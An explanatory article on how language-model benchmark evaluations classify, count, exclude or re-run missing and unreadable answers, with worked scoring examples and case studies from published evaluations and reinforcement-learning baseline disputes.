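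Liu and colleagues tested the bare question and two templates, or fixed texts placed around the question. One template puts the question in a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the other uses the chat format of Qwen's mathematics models. With the bare question, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the conversation template. The team suspects that Qwen2.5's pre-training included questions joined to their answers, and describes DeepSeek-V3-Base as "a nearly pure base model".

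A model with an answering rate of 100% can still get every question wrong. The judge's instructions allow for irrelevant content in an output, so a run-on output that begins with an attempt should count as answering. The answering rate therefore measures how often the model treated the prompt as a question to answer, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The templates changed accuracy a great deal too. Because this prompt had no demonstrations, the result doesn't show how often the same models would write another example after a few-shot prompt.

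The wording of the labels can change the result. In *Grad Detect* (2026), the judge chooses between correct, incorrect and "did not answer", which covers refusals, uncertainty without a definite answer, and outputs with no substantive content. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) also has three labels, including one for replies such as "I don't know", but it classes outputs that don't answer the question as hallucinated, together with false claims. The exercise about bus seats could count as a missing answer in the first study and as a hallucination in the second.

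*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels outputs correct, incorrect or invalid. The invalid class includes truncated outputs, excessive repetition, refusals and responses to faulty questions. This separates them from wrong answers, but an evaluator who wants to repair the test needs finer classes, because a longer output limit can fix truncation but not a refusal.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to show the judge the question. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) used GPT-4o to extract answers from unstructured outputs. GPT-4o sometimes answered the question itself when the output was unclear, so the researchers hid the question from it. But without the question, a judge can't tell that the 12 in the bus exercise has nothing to do with tickets. The evaluator can solve this by making two separate requests. In the first, the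 judge sees the question and decides only whether the output tries to answer it. In the second, the judge sees only the output and copies out the final answer.

### Check the classifier against people

Finally, people label a sample of outputs without seeing the program's labels, and the evaluator compares the two sets of labels. *Grad Detect* reports a manual review of 500 randomly chosen judgments, which found near-perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues report no such check of their answering rates. On the related task of identifying outputs in which a model reconsiders its solution, they found that GPT-4o-mini made mistakes, particularly when the outputs were long and complex. For that task they combined GPT-4o-mini with a keyword search. An evaluator could likewise combine a judge with the marker search and read the outputs on which they disagree.

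High overall agreement can hide poor performance on a rare class. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are non-answers. The judge finds 40 of them but also labels 19 of the other 950 outputs as non-answers. Its labels match the human labels on 971 outputs, or 97.1%. But only 40 of the 59 outputs it calls non-answers are correctly labeled, and it has missed a fifth of the true ones. A judge that never used the label would still match the human labels 95% of the time. The evaluator should therefore report the errors for each class separately and have people check extra outputs from the rare classes.

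The *CompassVerifier* team reduced the work of human labelling by starting with automatic judges. Three language models labelled each output, and the team set aside those on which all three agreed. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the disputed outputs with several prompts, and people labelled those that were still in dispute. This saves a lot of labour, but people never see a mistake that all the judges share. Having people label a small random sample of the outputs on which the judges agreed would catch some of these mistakes.

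### Compare a strict score with a lenient one

An evaluator can also estimate how many right answers extraction loses by scoring the same outputs twice. Luan and colleagues did this for the instruction prompt and for their full method, which uses plain labels and demonstrations. Their strict scorer was Math-Verify, a program that extracts mathematical answers and checks whether they are equivalent. Their lenient scorer was GPT-4o, which saw the question, the output and the reference answer and could accept an answer in any format. They then divided the scores:

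ratio = strict score / lenient score

The results below match the scores they give elsewhere for Llama-3.1-8B. Gaokao2023EN is a set of Chinese university-entrance problems in English.

| Benchmark and prompt | Strict score | Lenient score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao2023EN, instruction | 0.26 | 4.94 | 0.05 |
| Gaokao2023EN, full method | 23.38 | 24.42 | 0.96 |
| CMath, instruction | 16.21 | 22.67 | 0.72 |
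| CMath, full method | 52.10 | 53.91 | 0.97 |
| CollegeMath, instruction | 9.22 | 9.94 | 0.93 |
| CollegeMath, full method | 23.42 | 24.41 | 0.96 |

A ratio of 0.05 means that Math-Verify, the strict scorer, missed nearly all the answers that GPT-4o accepted. The percentages are consistent with a test of 385 questions, on which GPT-4o would have accepted 19 answers and Math-Verify one. Two more successful extractions would then have tripled the ratio, so the counts should appear beside it.

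The model scored under 5% even with lenient scoring, but reached 24.42% with the full method. Between the two prompts, the strict score rose by 23.1 points and the lenient score by 19.5, so about 84% of the improvement remains when GPT-4o does the scoring. Most of the questions the model newly got right had no acceptable answer anywhere in its earlier outputs, so the low ratio does not mean that extraction was its main problem. The ratio can't show whether those earlier outputs contained wrong answers or no answers, because both scorers give zero in either case.

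For the same reason, the ratio can be high even when the model often fails to answer. On CollegeMath, the ratio with the instruction prompt was 0.93, but the lenient score was less than half the model's score with the full method.

The choice of strict scorer also matters. The team's own scorer gave the CollegeMath outputs 2.91, while Math-Verify gave the same outputs 9.22. Dividing 2.91 by the lenient score gives a ratio of 0.29. On Gaokao2023EN, the team's scorer marked more answers correct than Math-Verify did, so neither is consistently stricter.

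*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports the strict score as its result and uses a lenient score only to explain failures. For Phi-4-Reasoning on GSM8K, it counts 234, 232 and 228 extraction failures with three different prompts. The prompts made little difference, so the cause was probably how the model ended its outputs or how the program read them.

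*Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) also scored the outputs twice, accepting right answers in the wrong format only the second time. Refusals and outputs over the length limit counted as wrong both times, so the difference between the two scores shows the effect of formatting alone. The paper used the second score in its analysis.

### Track format failures separately

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, needed to separate format failures from real mistakes to defend their main finding. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of 100 common words. At each turn the model received one or more words and had to update a running total, with only the total inside a pair of answer tags. With one word per turn, most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had made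 an error in more than half of its runs.

A model that could still add might be marked wrong because it no longer followed the answer format. To check for this, the team recorded the share of samples in which the answer tags were missing or did not contain a valid whole number. This share was generally around 0.1, and the team concluded that most errors were mistakes in carrying out the task. They still counted format failures as errors in the accuracy figures.

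A share of 0.1 is less reassuring for whole runs than for single turns, because one failure spoils a run. If a tenth of turns had format failures, independently, only about 21% of runs would get through 15 turns without one (0.9 to the fifteenth power). The effect would be smaller if the failures were concentrated in a few runs or models. The team also measured the accuracy of each turn without counting earlier mistakes. That measure fell over time too, and failures do not accumulate in it in the same way, so it supports their conclusion better.

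Qwen3-8B had a higher share of format failures because it wrote the whole sum inside the tags ("39 + 51 = 90") instead of only the total. In a test of arithmetic, this output would contain a correct answer that the extraction step missed. But this test didn't allow written working, so crediting the 90 would have given Qwen3-8B an advantage over models that followed the rules. How an output should be classified can depend on what the test is meant to measure.

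In another experiment, with ten words per turn, the share for Gemma 3 12B rose to 1.0. The conversation had filled the model's context window, so these failures were caused by its length. Without a record of why each output failed, the model would have seemed to suddenly lose its ability to follow instructions.

### Cases that are hard to classify

A run-on output can contain the right number by chance. Suppose a model answers the ticket question with 14 instead of 45, then invents a dozen exercises, about as many as fit into 512 tokens. If each exercise has a 2% chance of having the answer 45, there is about a 21% chance that at least one does. A program that takes the last number checks only one of them, so it would wrongly give the point about 2% of the time. A lenient judge that accepted the right answer anywhere in the output could do so ten times as often. On a test with four answer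 letters, each invented question has a one-in-four chance of matching, so the right letter would appear after 97% of wrong answers.

A judge that has the reference answer is especially prone to this error, because it can search the output for that exact number. Luan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reference answer, so some of the 19 answers it accepted on Gaokao2023EN may have been accidental matches. If so, the lenient score was too high and the true ratio was above 0.05. Cutting off the invented questions before judging prevents most of these matches. Some invented questions have no label, so the judge's instructions should also say that only an answer to the posed question counts.

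A model may also fail to answer mainly when it doesn't know the answer. The missing answer is then evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge, even though the output contains no mistake.

A higher rate of missing answers on hard questions doesn't prove such a gap, though, because harder questions may lead to longer outputs, which reach the limit more often. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base's incorrect responses to MATH questions averaged 1,039 characters and its correct ones 621. They think this is because harder questions need longer reasoning and produce more errors. They also point out that, with more room, a truncated response could have turned out correct, incorrect or badly formatted. Truncation is therefore weak evidence of what the model knew, even when it happens mostly on hard questions.

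*Pramana* (2026), a study of models tuned on a classical Indian method of reasoning, reports that parse failures were unrelated to difficulty. But it had only ten examples, six of which failed, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

An evaluator can group the questions by how many other models answer them correctly and compare the rate of non-answers in each group. If the rate is about the same for easy and hard questions, the missing answers probably have little to do with knowledge. If the rate rises with difficulty, the evaluator can score the unanswered multiple-choice questions by taking the option to which the model assigns the highest likelihood. If the model does no better than chance on these questions but does well on the ones it answered, the missing answers probably reflect a lack of knowledge.

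Some outputs still can't be classified with confidence. *ArgGYM* attributes most failures to errors of judgment but leaves 10.4% undecided, because those outputs were truncated or unreadable, or had no answer section.

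## Counting, excluding or re-running missing answers

Once the outputs are sorted, the evaluator has to decide how to treat missing answers, based on what the score is meant to measure. A company may want to know what its customers would get from a particular prompt. If a customer asks for the price of five tickets and the model writes about seats on a bus, the customer has no price, so the missing answer should count as a failure. A laboratory choosing a base model to tune wants to know what the model can do when well prompted. A missing answer doesn't show that, so the laboratory would do better to fix the prompt and ask again.

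### Does a base model's answer show what it can do?

The laboratory assumes that when a base model answers, the answer reflects its ability. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) dispute this for reasoning tests.

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting likely text, whether or not it is correct. Chan and colleagues compare testing such a model on reasoning to testing a tumour classifier on identifying a patient's gender from a scan. If the classifier did worse on older patients, that would not show that classifiers of this type are biased about gender, because nobody trained this one to recognise gender. In their view, a base model's correct answers are a by-product of predicting text, and its wrong answers need not be failed attempts at reasoning.

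They argue that better training data would not remove the problem, because good textbooks contain wrong answers too. They found that the training data of the open model OLMo 2 includes a passage demonstrating a "common mistake" in economics. A model that has learned from such passages might write "C" after "Answer:" and then explain why C is a mistake. A scoring program that takes the first letter would mark this wrong, even though the explanation might be sound.

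Their experiment uses pairs of short arguments like these:

```
If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,
If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,
```

"Sam made dinner" follows from the first, but "Ann had lunch" does not follow from the second, because Sam might have made dinner anyway. A model could produce both sentences without logic, using two mechanisms that earlier researchers had found in language models. One picks the name that has appeared only once, and the other copies the words that followed that name.

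Chan and colleagues made 7,600 prompts of each kind from 20 pairs of names and 380 pairs of actions, and gave them to 13 open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. An output counted only if it began with the exact sentence that the two mechanisms would produce, so "we cannot say for certain whether Ann had lunch" did not count. Most models produced the expected sentence for most prompts of both kinds. Gemma 3 1B was an exception and produced the invalid conclusion less often. When the researchers read the outputs of such exceptions, they found mostly near misses, with the wrong tense or a mixture of the two actions ("Ann had dinner"), so Gemma's lower rate did not come from detecting the fallacy.

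The result fits their argument, but the invalid prompts leave a text predictor few alternatives to the fallacy. They include no instruction to give a valid conclusion, and none obviously follows "Sam made dinner. Therefore,". A text that contains those words probably does go on to commit the fallacy. A fairer test would include demonstrations in which the right answer is "nothing follows". Chan and colleagues accept that demonstrations could help in theory, but think they often fail in practice because the model may copy only the format or the mix of answers. They also tested no instruction-tuned models, so the experiment can't show that tuning stops models from committing the fallacy.

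The best reply to them is that base models' scores often predict how well the same models reason after tuning. A developer choosing between models can use such a score without knowing whether the outputs were attempts to answer. Chan and colleagues accept this, but add that when a score rises after tuning, it is hard to separate better reasoning from better instruction following. The bar-exam results for Llama 2 7B are a good example. The quality of the prediction also depends on the test, and even Luan and colleagues' full prompt worked much better for models of very different sizes than for similar checkpoints.

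A base model's score can help a developer choose between clearly different models, but a low score is poor evidence that the model can't reason. The argument in *Position* also doesn't justify dropping only the non-answers. If a base model may not be attempting the question, some of its wrong answers are as uninformative as its non-answers, and those wrong answers would stay in the score.

### Four ways to calculate the score

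Suppose a test has n questions, the model answers a of them, and c of its answers are correct. An answer that the extraction program missed belongs in a, and in c if it is right. The evaluator can then calculate:

all-items score = c / n

answered-only score = c / a

range = from c / n to (c + n − a) / n

score with chance credit = (c + (n − a) / k) / n

The all-items score counts every missing answer as wrong, and the answered-only score leaves missing answers out. The range runs from the all-items score to the score the model would have if every missing answer were right. Chance credit adds 1/k of a point for each missing answer, which is what the model would earn on average by guessing among k options.

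In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, Model A answers 700 and gets 560 right, while Model B answers 980 and gets 735 right.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-items | 56.0% | 73.5% | B by 17.5 |
| Answered-only | 80.0% | 75.0% | A by 5.0 |
| Range | 56.0% to 86.0% | 73.5% to 75.5% | undecided |
| With chance credit | 63.5% | 74.0% | B by 10.5 |

Both rankings are calculated correctly. The all-items score is the answered-only score multiplied by the share of questions answered, so it depends on both how often the model answers and how often its answers are right. For model A, it is 80% × 70% = 56%.

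The range shows how much depends on A's 300 missing answers. If B got 75% of its 20 unanswered questions right, as it did on the rest, it would finish with 750 right. To tie, A would need to get 190 of its 300 right, or about 63%. The evaluator can find out whether A can do that by running those questions again.

The range covers only the missing answers and assumes that the evaluator has classified and marked the others correctly. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which adds about 3 points either way in a test of this size.

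Chance credit is mainly useful for comparing generated answers with likelihood scoring, which always picks an option and so benefits from lucky guesses. It can change a result considerably. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B often gave no option letter on the bar exam. Chance credit would raise that score from 18.5% to 29.2%, but the score after tuning only from 34.1% to 34.7%, so the gain from tuning would shrink from nearly 16 points to under 6. Chance credit makes no sense for a company measuring what its users get, because it would give model A the equivalent of 75 correct answers for outputs that contain no answer.

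### What exclusion assumes

The answered-only score estimates what a model would get on the whole test only if the model would have answered the skipped questions correctly as often as it did the others. That may be roughly true if a stray line break in the prompt template caused the non-answers at random. It is less likely if a length limit caused them, because hard questions tend to need longer answers.

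An evaluator can test the assumption by re-running the missing questions with a repaired prompt. Suppose model A's prompt lacked an "Answer:" label at the end. With the label added, A answers all 300 missing questions and gets 150 right. That is 50%, compared with 80% on the others, so the missing questions were harder. If its other answers stayed the same, A would have 710 right out of 1,000, and B would still be ahead.

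The new prompt might raise or lower accuracy, so the evaluator should also re-run some questions that A had already answered. Re-running the whole test on every model is better, because each final score then comes from a single prompt. Repeating the old prompt achieves little under greedy decoding, since the model should produce the same text again. With sampling, the evaluator can draw several outputs per question, calculate each question's accuracy among the outputs that contain an answer, and then average over questions. This gives a hard question that the model answers only occasionally the same weight as an easy one that it always answers.

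It also helps to compare the models on the questions both of them answered, which requires no new outputs. Suppose A and B have 690 such questions in common:

| Questions | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by both (690) | 552 (80.0%) | 566 (82.0%) |
| Answered only by A (10) | 8 (80.0%) | – |
| Answered only by B (290) | – | 169 (58.3%) |

These figures add up to the same totals as before, but B is now ahead by 2 points. Its answered-only score was lower than A's because B also answered 290 questions that A had left unanswered, and those were hard. This comparison is fair to both models, but it covers only the 690 questions. A could do better or worse than B on the others.

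Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, published results that allow a real check. They gave models 100 hard programming problems, five times each, and set a limit of 128,000 tokens per output. In 35 of its 500 runs, Qwen3.8-27B produced no code. The team reported its score with both denominators, and also with the limit raised to 250,000 tokens:

| Token limit | Runs without code | Correct, of all runs | Correct, of runs with code |
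|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 35 | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| 250,000 | 21 | 70.0% | 73.1% |

They also tried the same model in a "manager" set-up, in which fresh copies of it plan the work, write the program and revise it over several rounds. This set-up solved 28 (80%) of the 35 cases in which the single call had produced no code. It solved 92.4% of all 500, which works out at about 93% of the other 465. So the cases without code were somewhat harder than the rest, and leaving them out slightly inflates the model's score. This estimate is rough because it rests on seven failures and several runs may concern the same problem, but it agrees with the effect of the higher limit, which gave a score between the original two.

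These results are also a reason not to exclude every output that reaches the limit. Qwen3.8-27B reached it in 150 runs, and at least 115 of those contained code. According to Gao and colleagues, the model often found a solution and then kept checking it until the software cut it off.

The choice of denominator also changes a ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna produced code in all of its runs and solved 70.4%. It is 3.6 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B when all runs count, and 1.4 points behind when only runs with code count. Both gaps are smaller than the uncertainty of about 5 points in either model's score, so the table gives no good reason to prefer either model.

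### What evaluators do in practice

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on simple arithmetic and similar tasks, such as sorting a list, and excluded responses from which their program could not extract an answer. The program looks first for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "the answer is", then in code blocks and finally in the last lines. The team checked 500 responses by hand and found that extraction had succeeded in 98.7%. The failures were responses with contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endless repetition. The team called these "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations" and gave this as a reason to exclude them.

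That reasoning seems backwards. If the program is at fault, the model may have answered correctly, so counting the response as wrong would be unfair. If the model contradicts itself or repeats one character endlessly, a user gets no usable answer, so leaving the response out inflates the model's score. With 1.3% of responses missing, the choice changes a score of 80% by only about a point. But checking 500 responses across 53 models means fewer than ten per model, so the check could easily have missed a single model with many failures. It is also unclear how far the team applied the rule, because their published pseudocode appears to count every response in the total.

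Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework*, instead gave every invalid output the worst possible score. On yes-or-no questions, this means counting it as wrong. But they also asked for numbers, such as how many of up to 1,000 tweets were negative, and for those they measured the size of the error:

error = square root of the average of ((true number − model's number) / number of tweets)²

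Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so a few invalid outputs can dominate the result. Suppose 90 answers are each off by 0.2 on this scale, and 10 invalid outputs each get an error of 1. The overall error is then 0.37, nearly twice the 0.2 for the valid answers alone.

The share of valid numbers ranged from 84.7% to 93.7% across Shi and colleagues' datasets. They calculated that the worst-case rule added 0.074 to the error on datasets where each tweet has one label, and 0.057 where a tweet can have several. They concluded that formatting explains part of the difference in error between the two groups of datasets. Averaging their published results for 11 models gives errors of about 0.43 and 0.38 respectively, so formatting accounts for roughly a third of the gap. Without the separate figures for invalid outputs, a reader would have attributed the whole gap to counting ability.

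A missing answer can also make a result look better. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, studied how one false statement leads a model to make others. They took 111 answers containing a wrong fact, replaced that fact with either the correct one or a different wrong one, and checked the model's continuation for errors. The models refused to continue 5 times after a correct fact and 12 times after a wrong one. A refusal contains no factual claims, so a simple count would have treated it as free of errors.

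Sadi and colleagues treated refusals as missing and compared continuations after the correct fact with those after the wrong one, using only the 97 cases where the model refused in neither condition. The continuations were free of errors in 54.6% of cases after the correct fact and 60.8% after the wrong one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counting refusals as free of errors would have widened the gap in favour of the wrong fact from about 6 percentage points to about 10 or more.

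They had less success with truncated responses. Qwen3.6-27B often ran out of tokens while still reasoning, so they doubled its limit to 2,048 tokens. Even then, 47 of its 200 responses ended before giving an answer, and they excluded these. The excluded responses, almost a quarter of the total, probably include many to the questions the model found hardest, so its results may not hold for such questions.

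McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, counted missing answers as wrong but also reported them separately. They gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. "No conclusion" means that the model wrote something but did not commit itself to an answer. The last column follows from their percentages:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | No conclusion | Blank | Answered-only score |
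|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.1% | 21.9% | 0% | 0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 9.6% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 54.8% | 20.5% | 4.1% | 20.5% | 72.7% |

GPT-5 trails Grok 4.3 by 11 points on all questions but leads by over 9 on the questions it answered. Some of its missing answers were justified. Seven questions on one exam needed a result from an earlier question, which the prompt did not include. A model that rightly declined to answer them got no credit, while one that guessed could earn a point. Repairing such questions, or removing them for every model, would be better than choosing a rule for scoring the responses.

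McGee and colleagues attribute Gemini 2.0's blank responses to technical errors in the connection to the model or to content filters. A technical error isn't evidence about the model, so the evaluator should send the question again. If a filter blocked the response, a user would probably meet the same filter, so a score meant to describe the user's experience should include the blocked response.

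### Random guesses and repeated attempts in MMLU-Pro

*MMLU-Pro* (2024) introduced a harder version of MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four to make guessing less effective. But at least one of the project's own scoring scripts used to add random guesses. According to chigkim, in *Ollama-MMLU-Pro*, a modified copy of that script, the program picks an answer at random when it can't extract one, as the original did. The official score then includes any guesses that happen to be correct.

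The current instructions for the official code, TIGER-AI-Lab's *MMLU-Pro*, don't make clear whether it still does this. They don't mention random guesses. They describe options for re-running questions that got no answer or reached the token limit, but the code could still guess if the second attempt also fails. Anyone who uses the code should check what it does with an output that contains no answer letter.

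Replacing missing answers with random guesses changes a score little if few are missing. With ten options per question, the guesses add half a point to the score of a model with 5% of its answers missing. The greater danger is that guesses can hide a broken test. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests, EuroLLM 1.7B gave no readable answer to 94% of ordinary MMLU questions. With random guesses in their place, it would have scored between 24% and 29%, like a model that answered every question but did little better than chance.

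Random guesses also add noise. In the example above, between 60 and 90 of the guesses for model A's 300 missing answers would usually be right, which could move its score by 1.5 points either way. Adding the average chance credit of 75 instead avoids this. chigkim's version shows how many guesses the program made, how many were right, and the answered-only score, which leaves out all the guesses.

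Chance credit is also slightly harder to calculate for MMLU-Pro because its questions don't all have the same number of options. Hugging Face's leaderboard adjusted scores for guessing as if every question had ten. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine. The leaderboard's maintainers agreed and said they had used ten for consistency. Guessing would score between 10.2% and 14.0% on average, not 10%, depending on how many options the questions with fewer than ten have. ekurtic proposed adjusting each question by its own number of options. Chance credit should be calculated the same way, so a missing answer to a three-option question should earn a third of a point.

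Another option in the official code retries questions that the model got wrong, and TIGER-AI-Lab's sample command sets it to two retries. The instructions describe the option as useful for testing and for dealing with hallucinations. But if the program keeps a correct answer from a later attempt, the result is no longer comparable with an ordinary score. A model that guesses at random among ten options would score 10% with one attempt and 27% with up to two retries (1 − 0.9³). A model with an even chance of solving each problem on each attempt would rise from 50% to 87.5%.

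Re-running only the questions a model got wrong can raise its score but not lower it, so the decision to re-run a question should not depend on whether the answer was right. An evaluator can instead re-run every question the model left unanswered, because a program can identify these without the answer key.

### What to disclose

A reader can calculate all four scores from the number of questions, the number answered, the number correct and the number of options per question. An evaluation report should give these counts for each model and each benchmark, because an average over several benchmarks can hide one on which a model answered almost no questions. It should also break down the missing answers by cause and give the exact prompt, the stop strings, the token limit and the extraction rule. It should separately count any questions the evaluator removed for another reason, such as a leak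 into the training data.

For model A, with the non-answers and their causes made up for the example, the entry might look like this:

```
1,000 questions, four options each; 700 answered, 560 correct.
All-items score 56.0%; answered-only score 80.0%; range 56.0% to 86.0%.
300 missing: 240 began a new question, 45 reached the token limit,
15 were empty.
Re-run of the 300 with "Answer:" added to the prompt: 300 answered,
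150 correct.
```

The evaluator should choose the main score before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards could let them make either A or B the winner. For a test of what users get, the main score should be the all-items score with the prompt users would use. For a test of what a base model can do, it should be the all-items score after repairing the prompt and re-running every model. If that is impractical, the evaluator can report the original all-items score with its range and re-run a random sample of the missing questions. Re-running 50 of model A's 300 missing questions would estimate its accuracy on all 300 to within about 14 points. If 25 of the 50 were right, A's estimated overall score would be about 71%, with a margin of roughly 4 points from sampling.

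## How missing answers distort comparisons between models

Suppose a laboratory tests a model before and after extra training. At first the model answers 60% of the questions in the expected form and gets half of those right, so it scores 30%. After training it answers 95% in the expected form and gets 52% of those right, so it scores 49.4%. Most of the increase comes from answering more questions in the expected form, so the scores make the gain in ability look much larger than the two-point rise in accuracy on those questions suggests.

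If r is the share of questions answered and a is the accuracy of those answers, the gap between two scores splits exactly into two parts:

gap = average r × difference in a + average a × difference in r

In the example, the first part is 0.775 × 2 = 1.55 points and the second is 0.51 × 35 = 17.85 points. So about 92% of the gain comes from answering more often. The same effect put Model B ahead of Model A on the all-items score, although A's answers were right more often. (Like the answered-only score, the split is only a rough guide to ability.)

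Adding more questions doesn't fix this. It reduces random error, but the model with the formatting trouble loses points on the new questions too, so the misleading gap becomes more statistically significant. If both models fail to answer equally often, their ranking stays the same but the gap shrinks. When both answer 60% of the questions, a 10-point difference in accuracy on those questions becomes a 6-point difference in score.

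### Gains from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model writes solutions and a program rewards those with the right final answer, making the model more likely to produce similar outputs. The program has to find the answer first, so a correct solution gets no reward if it is in a form the program can't read. Training can therefore raise a model's score by teaching it the expected form, by improving its mathematics, or both.

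Liu and colleagues, whose answering-rate experiment found that Qwen2.5 models answered most reliably without a template, also measured accuracy with different prompts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens:

| Prompt | Average | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations | 23.8 | 3.3 | 22.5 | 61.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 |
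| Conversation template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen chat template | 26.5 | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 |
| No template | 38.2 | 20.0 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 |

(The paper prints the last AIME score as 0.2, but only 20.0 gives the stated average.)

Liu and colleagues then trained this model with reinforcement learning and reached an average of 51.4. They did the same with the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which reached 42.1. The apparent gain depends on which untrained score one subtracts:

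| Prompt for the untrained model | Gain, 7B | Gain, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation template | 51.4 | 34.2 |
| Four demonstrations | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| Qwen chat template | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| No template | 13.2 | 9.0 |

All of these subtractions are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who always uses the Qwen template gains 24.9 points. For a claim about reasoning, 13.2 is the better figure, because before training, the model could already score 38.2 without a template. Liu and colleagues report both baselines and regard the one without a template as the faithful measure of the base model.

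The AMC score in the row with four demonstrations is consistent with a test of 40 questions, while the other nonzero AMC scores are consistent with one of 83, so the questions were probably not the same. Leaving AMC out changes the gain little, to 24.5 points over the prompt with four demonstrations and 12.4 over the question alone.

Other training runs also suggest that much of the gain came from recovering an ability the model already had. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model separately with each template and with none. The runs started with very different scores, but all reached around 40% when given a suitable set of training problems. With the Qwen template, the best result came from training on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder competition problems in the test. Arithmetic problems are unlikely to have taught the model competition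 mathematics. The team concludes that the template had destroyed this ability and that training rebuilt it.

Developers who choose between models by their scores before reinforcement learning can also discard the better candidate. The team tested a publicly released version of a small Llama model that had extra pre-training on mathematical text, and it scored 6.0. They then trained a copy further on questions joined to their solutions, and its score fell to 0.14. After reinforcement learning, however, the copy scored 20.7 and the first model 14.8.

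The limit on output length can also change which model leads. With 3,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues' trained 7B model leads DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 51.4 to 28.5. R1-Distill takes the lead with 54.7 when the limit is raised to 8,000. Its developers trained it to write long solutions, so its score at 3,000 tokens mostly measured how many of them fit.

### The disputed baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They found that most of the papers gave the untrained model a score well below the figure from its developers or from a standardised test. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had when it was tested properly. They suspected that the untrained models' low scores came from wrong prompt formats, weak answer extraction, poor sampling settings and unequal length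 limits.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, got much of its attention because training seemed to work even when the rewards were random. It puts untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 49% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while the standardised test gives 64.3%. The last column below adds each reported gain to 49 and subtracts 64.3:

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Approximate gain over 64.3% |
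|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 14 |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 | 6 |
| The right format | 16.4 | 1 |

Rewarding the format alone brought the model's score to about 65%, almost exactly what it scores under the standardised test without training. Measured from the lower baseline, random rewards produce about three quarters of the gain that correct rewards do. Measured from the higher baseline, they produce a little under half.

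The last column mixes two test set-ups, though, and a reader of the review objected to this kind of comparison. A better set-up might also add 15 points to the trained models' scores, in which case the original gains would stand. The authors agreed that someone should test all the models in the same way, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained models. They also concede that comparing a trained model's zero-shot score with a few-shot baseline is not entirely fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt. Because of the objection, the review can establish that the reported gains lack good support, but not that they were zero.

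For one trained model there is a direct check. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, the source of the 64.3% figure, ran base models and several released trained models through a single set-up. (Prabhu is an author of both papers.) One of the trained models was Liu and colleagues' 7B model:

| MATH500 | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
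|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, baseline with Qwen template | 50.6 | 80.0 | 29.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, baseline without template | 69.0 | 80.0 | 11.0 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.3 | 79.4 | 15.1 |

The trained model scored almost the same in both studies, while the untrained model's score varied by 18 points. The objection requires the better set-up to raise both models' scores equally, and here it did not. Two other trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 12 points on MATH500 in the same set-up. These gains are real but much smaller than they would appear against a weak baseline. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, higher than all three of these trained models.

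Some inflated gains have causes other than missing answers. Liu and colleagues' model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 in their single run, but averaged 28.0% when Hochlehnert and colleagues ran it ten times. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

A standardised test can also disadvantage a base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues scored the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B base model at 3.3% on MATH500, its instruction-tuned version at 57.5% and the 7B base model at 64.6%. It is hard to believe that the small base model could do almost no mathematics, and its outputs would probably show that it failed to answer in the expected form.

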